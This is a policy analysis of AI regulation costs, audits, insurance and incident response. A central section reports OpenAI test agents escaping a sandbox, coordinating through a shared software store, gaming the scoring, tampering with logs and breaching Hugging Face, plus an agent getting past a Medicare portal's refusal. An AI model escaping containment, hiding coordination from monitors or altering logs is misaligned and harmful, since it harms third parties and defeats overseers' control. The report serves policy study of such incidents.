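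The expense of caution can lead to deaths, because richer people can afford safer homes and better medical care. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the free-market think tank CEI, says Wildavsky concluded from this that safety rules must at least prevent more deaths than they cause. A rule that delays a dangerous AI model might pass this test, but it might fail if it also delays a model that helps doctors find cancer.

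### What the rules cost developers

Many of the published estimates of what AI rules cost come from people with a stake in the result. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). That draft was more demanding than the other versions then under negotiation. The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months to test each model, plus outside testers and more documentation.

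The US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the cost of its own proposed reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock compared to an email every few months. An agency has some reason to make its rules look cheap. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart asked three chatbots to check the figure as if they were compliance officers. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, which favours free markets. He used a similar method in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), which criticises New York's RAISE Act. The bill then required independent audits, but the final law doesn't. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a German government cost estimate for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants.

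| Rule | Who made the estimate | Cost to one company |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Parliament's 2023 draft | The Future Society | €0.8–1.4 million per model |
| EU, high-risk systems | Germany's Federal Statistical Office | About $600,000 to start, then $100,000 a year |
| US federal reporting rule | Bureau of Industry and Security | 333 hours a year if 15 companies report |
| US federal reporting rule | Chatbots, for Rinehart | 280–1,140 hours in the first year |
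| New York bill, June 2025 | Chatbots, for Rinehart | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |

At $200 an hour, complying with the New York bill would cost between $214,000 and $562,000 in the first year. These figures are guesses, because they rest on chatbot estimates rather than experience of complying with a law. Official estimates can also be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a US Government Accountability Office review of 200 of them, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

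The bureau estimated a total of 5,000 hours for between zero and 15 companies. If only five had to report, as Winter and Bullock expected, each would spend 1,000 hours, three times the figure in the table. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for business, asked its members and concluded that even 333 hours per company, the average if 15 reported, was too low, because engineers, testers, forecasters and lawyers would all have to contribute. It gave no estimate of its own, but asked for yearly reports instead of quarterly ones.

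The Future Society estimated compliance costs at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. Those percentages look small partly because the investment includes chips that a developer can reuse. For a model the size of GPT-4, the estimate is about €1 million in compliance costs on an investment of €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million. Compliance would cost between 2% and 3% of that amount, which most companies would still consider affordable.

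The cost of complying with the state laws is harder to estimate. A fiscal analysis of California's SB 53 for the California Legislature lists costs to the state, which may bear little relation to what developers pay. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York also charge large developers for the cost of supervising them. But complying with a second state's law may cost less than complying with the first. New York amended its law to resemble California's more closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests this could make it easier for large developers to operate in both states.

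In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of leading AI developers. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed the bill in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). The testimony gives no cost estimate, but it argues that companies would face fines of up to $3 million for failing to hire auditors, when neither the auditors nor the standards they would apply exist yet. It also objects that the bill forbids "unreasonable" catastrophic risk without defining it, so a developer can't tell whether a 0.1% chance is acceptable. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, one critic told a committee that the bill would allow even his next-door neighbour to be an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could do the audits.

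*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) replies that the audits don't begin until 2028, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing skills and standards. The auditors' task is also fairly simple, since they only need to check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. This makes the law easier to comply with but limits what an audit can achieve.

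None of the estimates in the table includes delay, which could cost far more than paperwork. If a new model would earn its developer $2 million a day, three months of extra testing after the model is otherwise ready would cost the developer about $180 million, more than a hundred times The Future Society's highest estimate. If testers can do the same work while engineers are still training the model, there may be no delay. Delay also costs society less than it costs the developer if customers can use a rival's model in the meantime.

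Salaries may also understate the cost, because few people can do this work. The Future Society assumed that a specialist tester earns about €425,000 a year. If 20 such testers would otherwise have done safety research worth €1 million each, moving them into audits costs society €20 million, not just the €8.5 million in salaries. NetChoice argues more crudely that every dollar spent on compliance is a dollar not spent on AI capabilities and safety research, which is true only if a company's budget is fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes easing the shortage by training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills. Until that happens, new auditors will come largely from among existing specialists.

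### Why companies haven't already paid

If testing and monitoring save more than they cost, developers should already be paying for them, and a public programme may only pay again for the same work. Whether this objection holds depends on who receives the savings. In the hypothetical table below, each measure costs a developer $2 million a year.

| Measure | Gain to the developer | Gain to everyone else | Would the developer do it anyway? | Net value added by a programme |
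|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an agent for wrongful refunds | $5 million | $3 million | Yes | $0 |
| Telling rivals about near-misses | $1 million | $4 million | No | $3 million |
| Filing a report that few people read | $0 | $1 million | No | −$1 million |

A programme that requires all three adds $6 million of benefits at a cost of $4 million, and it would do better without the report. An analyst who ignores additionality would credit it with $14 million of benefits at a cost of $6 million.

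Supporters rely on cases like the near-misses. When a company's decision affects people who have no part in it, economists call the effect an *externality*. The refund company might spend a week explaining to its rivals how its agent found the administrator's password. The rivals would avoid the same failure, but the refund company would do all the work and perhaps suffer some embarrassment. A *public good* is an extreme case. People can enjoy the benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay.

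Mengesha argues that preparing for AI crises is a public good, because everyone benefits if society can absorb a shock, while developers gain from being first. Developers also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a published promise to stop under certain conditions would weaken their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. He cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund and all lose if the total falls below a threshold. When players don't know exactly where the threshold is, they contribute too little, even though they understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate. AI developers similarly disagree about how much safety work is enough.

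Market failure is a weaker justification for spending on everyday incidents. Jackson found that the costs of AI incidents so far had fallen largely on the people and organisations that caused them. If he is right, those organisations already have a good reason to prevent most such incidents.

Companies have much less incentive to prevent losses larger than they could pay. If a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year, a twentieth of society's. The everyday benefits of evaluation and incident response are the easiest to demonstrate, but companies are also most likely to pay for those themselves. The case for public money is therefore stronger for severe incidents, where the benefits are harder to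 prove.

### What companies have promised

Developers do a good deal voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published if-then commitments for their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law, while other parts of the industry fought it.

They went further in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external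 auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government can't force companies to comply.

Sceptics can fairly say that if developers carry out these promises, a public programme that pays for the same evaluators and auditors will add little. But the promises fit the argument about public goods. Anthropic was willing to admit evaluators on its own, which is a relatively small burden, but it could lose its place in the market by slowing down, and Amodei wants companies to coordinate on that. The promises also followed a summer of incidents and several new state laws, so they don't show what developers would have done without public pressure.

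Brundage and colleagues point to American banks and nuclear power plants as precedents for auditors who work inside a company with the same access to information as its employees, but in both cases the arrangement is part of government regulation. After Three Mile Island, American utilities created a private body to inspect one another's reactors, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. That body has a strong reputation, but the utilities also faced a federal regulator that could close their plants.

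Brundage and colleagues doubt that the market alone would produce enough AI audits. Some developers see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Others, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little emphasis on selling products, so cautious customers cannot put pressure on them.

### What insurers can price

Insurance is another way to give companies a financial reason to be careful. In the RAND report *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest that insurers, investors and large buyers could reward safer developers without waiting for governments.

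This should work reasonably well for ordinary failures. If 1,000 shops each have a 2% chance a year of losing $50,000 to a faulty refund agent, an insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $1 million, and between 11 and 29 claims in most years. It can charge each shop $1,000 plus a margin. If audited agents fail half as often, it can charge their users $500 less, and many shops will ask for audits.

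If all the shops use the same model, it could fail everywhere at once. One such failure every 50 years would still cost the insurer $1 million a year on average, but it would have to pay the full $50 million in a single year. For a new kind of disaster, it wouldn't know the average either. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) identify the lack of past losses as the main obstacle to insuring frontier AI (the most capable systems). Carpenter also co-wrote the proposal to have underwriters price AI disaster stories. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it, according to Brundage and colleagues, who expect insurance to help mainly with the risks of using AI systems, not with the more uncertain risks of developing the most advanced ones.

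Carpenter and colleagues point out that a large industry now insures against terrorism, which seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. Congress made this possible in 2002 by requiring certain insurers to offer the cover and promising that the government would pay most of the losses above a threshold. If total insured losses are below a limit set by law, the Treasury must later recover some or all of that money through surcharges on insurance premiums. The programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run, but the government could have to pay vastly more after a major attack. In one modelled attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The precedent supports a partnership between insurers and government, but it is poor evidence that insurers could cover an AI catastrophe alone.

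### The charge that testing legitimises development

The opposite objection is that tests and audits make dangerous work look responsible. Siméon Campos, a co-founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, made this argument in 2023 about developers' if-then commitments, which he thought understated the risks and left out basic steps of risk management. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to advanced AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right that nobody knows how to control an AI much more intelligent than people, a developer could pass every available test and still cause a disaster.

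Weak requirements can do harm. A developer that passes an audit can show the certificate to investors and politicians, and legislators who voted for audits may feel they have dealt with the problem. Under the Illinois law, developers also write the framework that auditors apply, so they can make audits easier to pass by keeping their promises vague. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, gives the example of a developer promising that it "may" consult outside experts. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Burgher Gray, warns of "compliance theater", in which developers document tests that do little to predict a catastrophe. NetChoice also calls audits theatre, but its remedy is to remove them.

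These critics reject one of the everyday benefits that supporters claim. Brundage and colleagues expect good audits to make people more confident about investing in frontier AI and using it in important work. To someone who thinks the technology should be stopped, extra investment is harmful even if every statement in the audit is true, and tests that falsely reassure people would make the problem worse.

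The effect of a weak measure depends partly on whether it replaces stronger ones or makes them more likely. Suppose campaigners have a 20% chance of winning a strict law that would halve the risk of catastrophe, an expected reduction of 10%. An audit law would lower the risk by 4%, but would add nothing if the strict law also passed. Passing the audit law would raise the expected risk if it cut the strict law's chance to less than about 13%, and would lower it if that chance stayed the same or rose.

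Recent US state laws give some support to the view that weak laws lead to stronger ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes how California passed a transparency law in September 2025, New York followed in December, and Illinois then added audits. But New York's legislature had originally approved audits too, and the requirement disappeared during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Nobody knows what the three states would have passed without a transparency law available as a compromise.

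Supporters can also answer that strict limits need people who can enforce them. A treaty banning AI systems above a certain capability would be useless if inspectors couldn't measure that capability. The proposed AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would need many of the skills that evaluators are developing now. This is a good reason to fund those skills, but it doesn't justify treating a passed test as permission to continue. Brundage and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off, and they want an official body to check the auditors.

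### What each objection would cut

The objections support cuts to different parts of a programme. The table uses a hypothetical $100 million budget, with $20 million for testing ordinary reliability, $30 million for testing dangerous capabilities, $15 million for audits and reports, and $35 million for monitoring and incident response. In this example, developers would pay for $15 million of the monitoring anyway to protect their own customers.

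| Objection | What it would cut | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery usually works better than prediction | $20–50 million of tests, depending on how many concern disasters from which people couldn't recover | Monitoring, incident response and audits |
| Innovation shouldn't need permission | $15 million of compulsory audits and reports, and any test required before release | Voluntary tests, monitoring and incident response |
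| Specialists have better things to do | Duplicate tests and unread reports | Work that nobody else is doing |
| Companies would pay anyway | $35 million of reliability tests and monitoring | Dangerous-capability tests, audits and shared response |
| Testing legitimises development | $15 million of audits against companies' own standards | Tests and inspections that can lead to a binding limit |

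A minister can't add these cuts together, because the reasons for them conflict. Wildavsky's argument is a reason not to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities unless testers know what to look for. The additionality argument supports keeping those tests, because companies have too little reason to pay for them. These arguments give the least reason to cut the remaining $20 million, which would fund monitoring and response, including a public emergency team and a channel for sharing near-misses. People who want AI development halted would object to this spending only if a government offered it as a substitute for stronger limits.

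## What monitoring and incident response have achieved so far

Most of the objections to further spending hardly apply to monitoring and incident response, but a response team is worth paying for only if it notices failures and acts on them in time. Two breaches by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 provide the most detailed evidence so far on whether this happens. Neither was a catastrophe, so avoiding losses through a quicker response would have been an everyday benefit.

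### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The AI agents being tested got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, to look for material that would help them pass the test. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

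In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed chronology, which the table condenses.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Tried to reach the internet, left one another messages in a shared software store, and eventually got online | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the software store | Responders investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
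| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Found another way online and collected login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
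| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found the link to Hugging Face, told the company and began containment |
| 21–29 July | – | OpenAI told the public and shut down the prototype and related models |

The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The staff on call traced its alert to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but they let the test run. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, which makes their decision easier to understand. If they had paused the test until someone understood the messages, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the company accepts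 that some could have prompted an earlier response.

An earlier alert in July would also have helped. The agents got online on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI had about three days to catch them before they took any data. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and was about different activity inside OpenAI's own network. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own.

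Speed alone would not have been enough, though. On 5 July, responders took the software store offline the same day they received the alert. They fixed the flaws they knew about, but the agents found a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. The incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were working together, so the response had not addressed the behaviour that exploited the flaws.

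Before the response on 19 and 20 July, the agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems, and agents in one test had got back in partly by using keys that earlier agents had left behind. Within hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 places where they exchanged messages. Nobody knows what the agents would have done with another week. The call to Hugging Face did less to limit the damage, since Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, but it helped both companies work out who the attacker was.

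OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the software store, about the flaws the agents had exploited and helped it check the fixes. This made other businesses that use the software safer, at no charge to them.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*. Tampering would have been much worse because it could have harmed anyone who downloaded the altered files.

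Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR employees and one from the research organisation Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a blog post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not see everything the models had written. That period excludes the warnings in May and everything OpenAI did after the attack, so the evidence about its response comes mainly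 from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and got around the site's refusal to give it some information. It saw unpublished statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

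Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a fairly exact chronology, drawn from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening.

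The flaw therefore remained open for 88 days after the agent used it. For 54 of them, OpenAI had no record of the breach. For another 29, OpenAI knew but had not told the Australians, and the agency took the last five. Faster notification could have removed at most about a third of the delay, while a monitor that caught the agent on the day could have removed nearly all of it. (The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute waited a further four days to hear, but the site was already offline.)

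The agent had finished reading the statistics long before anyone at OpenAI noticed, so nothing the company did afterwards could have stopped it. Telling Services Australia sooner would have shortened the period in which someone else could use the same flaw. That risk was real, since OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". But as far as anyone knows, the site held no patient records, so a thief might not have gained much.

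Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The warning came late, but it led the agency to close a vulnerable site, and the responsible minister asked officials to move the data to a better-protected one.

The Australian government responded with a task force, a forensic investigation and a review of its other systems, and researchers lost access to the portal. An earlier email from OpenAI would have prevented little of this, because an AI agent breaking into a national health system would have prompted an investigation anyway. But it might have spared OpenAI much public anger. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI now promises to notify them immediately,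 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Whether the responses paid for themselves

The response to the two breaches was expensive for OpenAI. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. By early October, it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips. This is about $3 per chip per hour, close to an ordinary rental price, so the figure may not include staff costs. At $500,000 a day, the search would cost $100 million in 200 days, as much as the hypothetical programme costs in a year.

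Better monitoring would have saved little of this money, because checking a run takes roughly the same computing power whether a company does it immediately or months later. Checking immediately mainly gives a victim time to close a flaw or a developer time to stop the next attack.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If the search takes 100 days, costs $50 million and accounts for 100 of those warnings, the warnings must save their recipients an average of $500,000 each for the search to break even. A saving that large is conceivable for a company with an open route into its main systems, but seems unlikely for a statistics website. The calculation leaves out what OpenAI learns about its own models, which could be worth more than the warnings.

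Neither case had a controlled comparison to show what would have happened without the response. The published record is also skewed, because it consists mostly of responses that came too late. When a monitor stops an agent in its first minute, there is usually no victim to notify and nothing for a newspaper to report. Companies may also leave out failures that embarrass them. The security executive who counted roughly 30 disclosed cases for TechRadar thinks the real number is over 80.

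OpenAI says the guardrails in its commercial products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after it knew what to look for. A fairer test would mix records of the attack with thousands of ordinary hacking tests and count how often the guardrails raised a false alarm. It would also need to check whether the person on call would have acted, since the alert of 27 June failed at that stage.

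METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*. Investigators could then repeat an episode with and without an alarm, which would be close to a controlled experiment. This would show how often the alarm stops an attack, but not how much the victims would have lost.

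### Ten practices from the US government

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 address many of the failures in these two cases. Both breaches fit the agencies' definition of a control incident, since nobody had told the agents to break in. The agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May would probably count as a near-miss. A company using these categories would have had a reason to record that attempt two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

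The practices follow an incident through five phases, which The National Law Review describes in detail.

Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. Developers should give agents only the access they need, use disposable infrastructure where possible, and restrict network traffic to approved destinations. Many agents shared OpenAI's software store over many runs, which made it useful to them as a message board. Developers should expect agents to find any gaps. They also need a scale for judging severity, regular drills, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Senior leaders should accept the risks before a test starts or resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

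**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Developers should define what each agent may do and then monitor its reasoning, its outputs and the network. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that an agent would touch only if it had left its permitted area. Developers need to test the monitors and must prevent agents from altering the logs. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that agents in the July tests had tried to tamper with logs.

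**Respond (practices 5 and 6).** After an alarm, an automatic system should shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. Staff should preserve the models and records, and people should verify the important facts. If investigators use AI to analyse the evidence, they should cross-check it with a model from a different family. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In the Hugging Face case, human judgement delayed the response more than the agents' speed did. An automatic shutdown would deal with both problems but also interrupt many harmless tests, especially those designed to make agents hack things.

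**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting, developers should rebuild damaged systems from clean copies, check that alarms and off switches work, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it took the software store offline, and the agents were online again the next day.

For AI incidents, the agencies also warn that recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make it harder to detect. An agent rewarded in training for breaking the rules may break them more often. OpenAI had trained the prototype during the weeks when agents could use the first message board, and agents running on the prototype later devised a second board.

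Under practices 8 to 10, developers should notify victims, meet their legal duties to report, and tell the public as early as feasible. The agencies also ask them to voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI, the US testing centre, and with a counterpart at the NSA.

These practices are too new for anyone to know how well they work, and companies can ignore them. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. TechRadar's contributor points out that about half of the disclosed incidents affected outsiders, who weren't testing agents. He recommends that potential victims keep their own records where an agent can't reach them, and check the agent's account of its actions. Services Australia did something similar when it searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported. The contributor also cites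 long delays at other companies, including the 72 days Anthropic took to detect a false tip that its model had sent to the police.

### What developers must report by law

Legislators have started to require some reporting, but the main laws focus on severe harm. The table summarises the rules for developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
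| California, SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Without undue delay. A voluntary code sets limits from two to 15 days, with five for serious cyberattacks |

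The California law might well not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died or was injured, and the law uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The attack might still have qualified as deception, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls and tried to alter logs. But a lawyer could argue that this happened during a test of hacking ability and did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

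European law is also open to interpretation. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the tested version had fewer safeguards than the commercial one. OpenAI could also dispute whether the theft of some code and data amounts to serious harm to property.

Even a law that clearly covered the attack would have made little difference to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, so California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

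A reporting deadline would have mattered more in the Medicare case. With a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have reported the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, and with a 72-hour deadline, 26 days earlier. But these deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The state laws also require companies to report to state officials, who would then have had to tell the Australian government.

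Some legislators want broader rules. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A US Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report such incidents. A duty to notify the victim directly would have helped Services Australia more than a duty to notify a regulator. None of the three laws in the table requires developers to report a near-miss that causes no harm, so the failed attempt of 8 May would have stayed private under all three.

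### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Airlines have shared reports of near-misses for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to approach the airport. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA pilots.

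The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can send a confidential report to NASA, which runs the system because it has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter, warn whoever can fix the problem, and add the report to a public database. In return, the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

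There is good evidence that people report more mistakes when they can do so confidentially and without punishment. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that gave aviation staff this protection. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

It is much harder to show that the reports prevented accidents. Flying on US airlines became far safer over the following decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved at the same time. In the same month as the TWA crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to fit large aircraft with an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which addresses the same danger. Analysts can't measure progress by the number of reports either, because a rise may mean that a hazard is growing or that more people are willing to describe it. The strongest support comes from individual cases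 in which a report led someone to correct a misleading chart or a confusing procedure, and from the TWA crash, where a shared warning might have saved 92 lives.

AI developers would have trouble copying aviation's reporting system exactly. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain similar aircraft, so removing names is usually enough to keep a report anonymous, and its lesson applies widely. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so even without names, a report of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would not stay anonymous for long. Protection for individual employees might be easier to copy. With it, a member of the team that noticed the message board in May could have described it to an outside analyst, who might have recognised its importance before the leaders of OpenAI's response did.

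Even a large collection of near-misses doesn't prevent accidents unless someone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board then searched existing records of flights at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 and found more than 15,000 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the gap was under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had had access to this information for years but had kept the helicopter route open.

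## Whether evaluations change decisions for the better

The records of close calls near Reagan airport could have saved lives only if officials had used them to close the helicopter route. Likewise, an evaluation of an AI system is worth paying for only if some result would make a company or government act differently, and if acting differently is usually an improvement. Economists call the average size of that improvement the *value of information*.

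Suppose the refund company could install a stricter check on receipts for $40,000. It thinks there is a 25% chance that its agent accepts edited receipts, which would cost $600,000 over a year. Without a test, the company should install the check, because the expected loss of $150,000 is larger than the price. With a perfectly accurate test, it would install the check only if the test found the problem, so its expected spending would fall from $40,000 to $10,000. The test is therefore worth up to $30,000. An advocate can't credit the test with preventing the $600,000 loss, because the company would have installed the check anyway. The test is worth nothing if the managers would install the check whatever the result.

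### A test that makes mistakes

The three-policy example assumed that the government's test was never wrong. Real tests miss some dangerous systems and raise false alarms about some safe ones. Let d be the chance that the test flags a dangerous system, and f the chance that it flags a safe one. As before, the chance of danger is 10%, an unrestricted dangerous system causes a loss of 200, a restriction costs 40 and the capacity costs 3. If the government restricts the system whenever the test flags it:

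Average cost = 3 + 0.1 × [40d + 200 × (1 − d)] + 0.9 × 40f = 23 − 16d + 36f

Doing nothing costs 20 on average. The table compares that with tests of different quality.

| Dangerous systems flagged (d) | Safe systems flagged (f) | Average cost | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7.0 | 13.0 better |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 | 6.2 better |
| 50% | 10% | 18.6 | 1.4 better |
| 80% | 30% | 21.0 | 1.0 worse |
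| 50% | 20% | 22.2 | 2.2 worse |

The system is probably safe, so false alarms matter a great deal. Raising f by ten percentage points adds 3.6 to the average cost, while raising d by ten points saves only 1.6. Out of 1,000 systems, even the fairly good test in the second row would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so most of its alarms would be false. The government should still act on them, because a 47% chance of losing 200 is worse than paying 40. It should ignore an alarm only if the chance of danger is still below 20% after it.

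A test's misses do more harm when the government would otherwise have restricted the system. If the chance of danger is 30%, the average loss is 60 from doing nothing and 40 from restricting the system at once. The test in the second row still does better than both, with an average loss of 27.4. But the test in the bottom row has an average loss of 44.6, which is worse than restricting at once, mainly because its false reassurance leads the government to permit half of the dangerous systems it would have stopped.

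All these figures hold only if somebody acts on the alarm. With d at 80% and f at 10%, acting on every alarm saves 9.2 before subtracting the cost of the capacity, so the government must act on about a third of them to recover the 3 it spent. False alarms make the government less likely to act. Mengesha points out that they erode the credibility of a warning system and create pressure to relax its standards.

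### Decisions that tests changed

OpenAI made two of the best-documented decisions of this kind in 2026. In August, it said it could not rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

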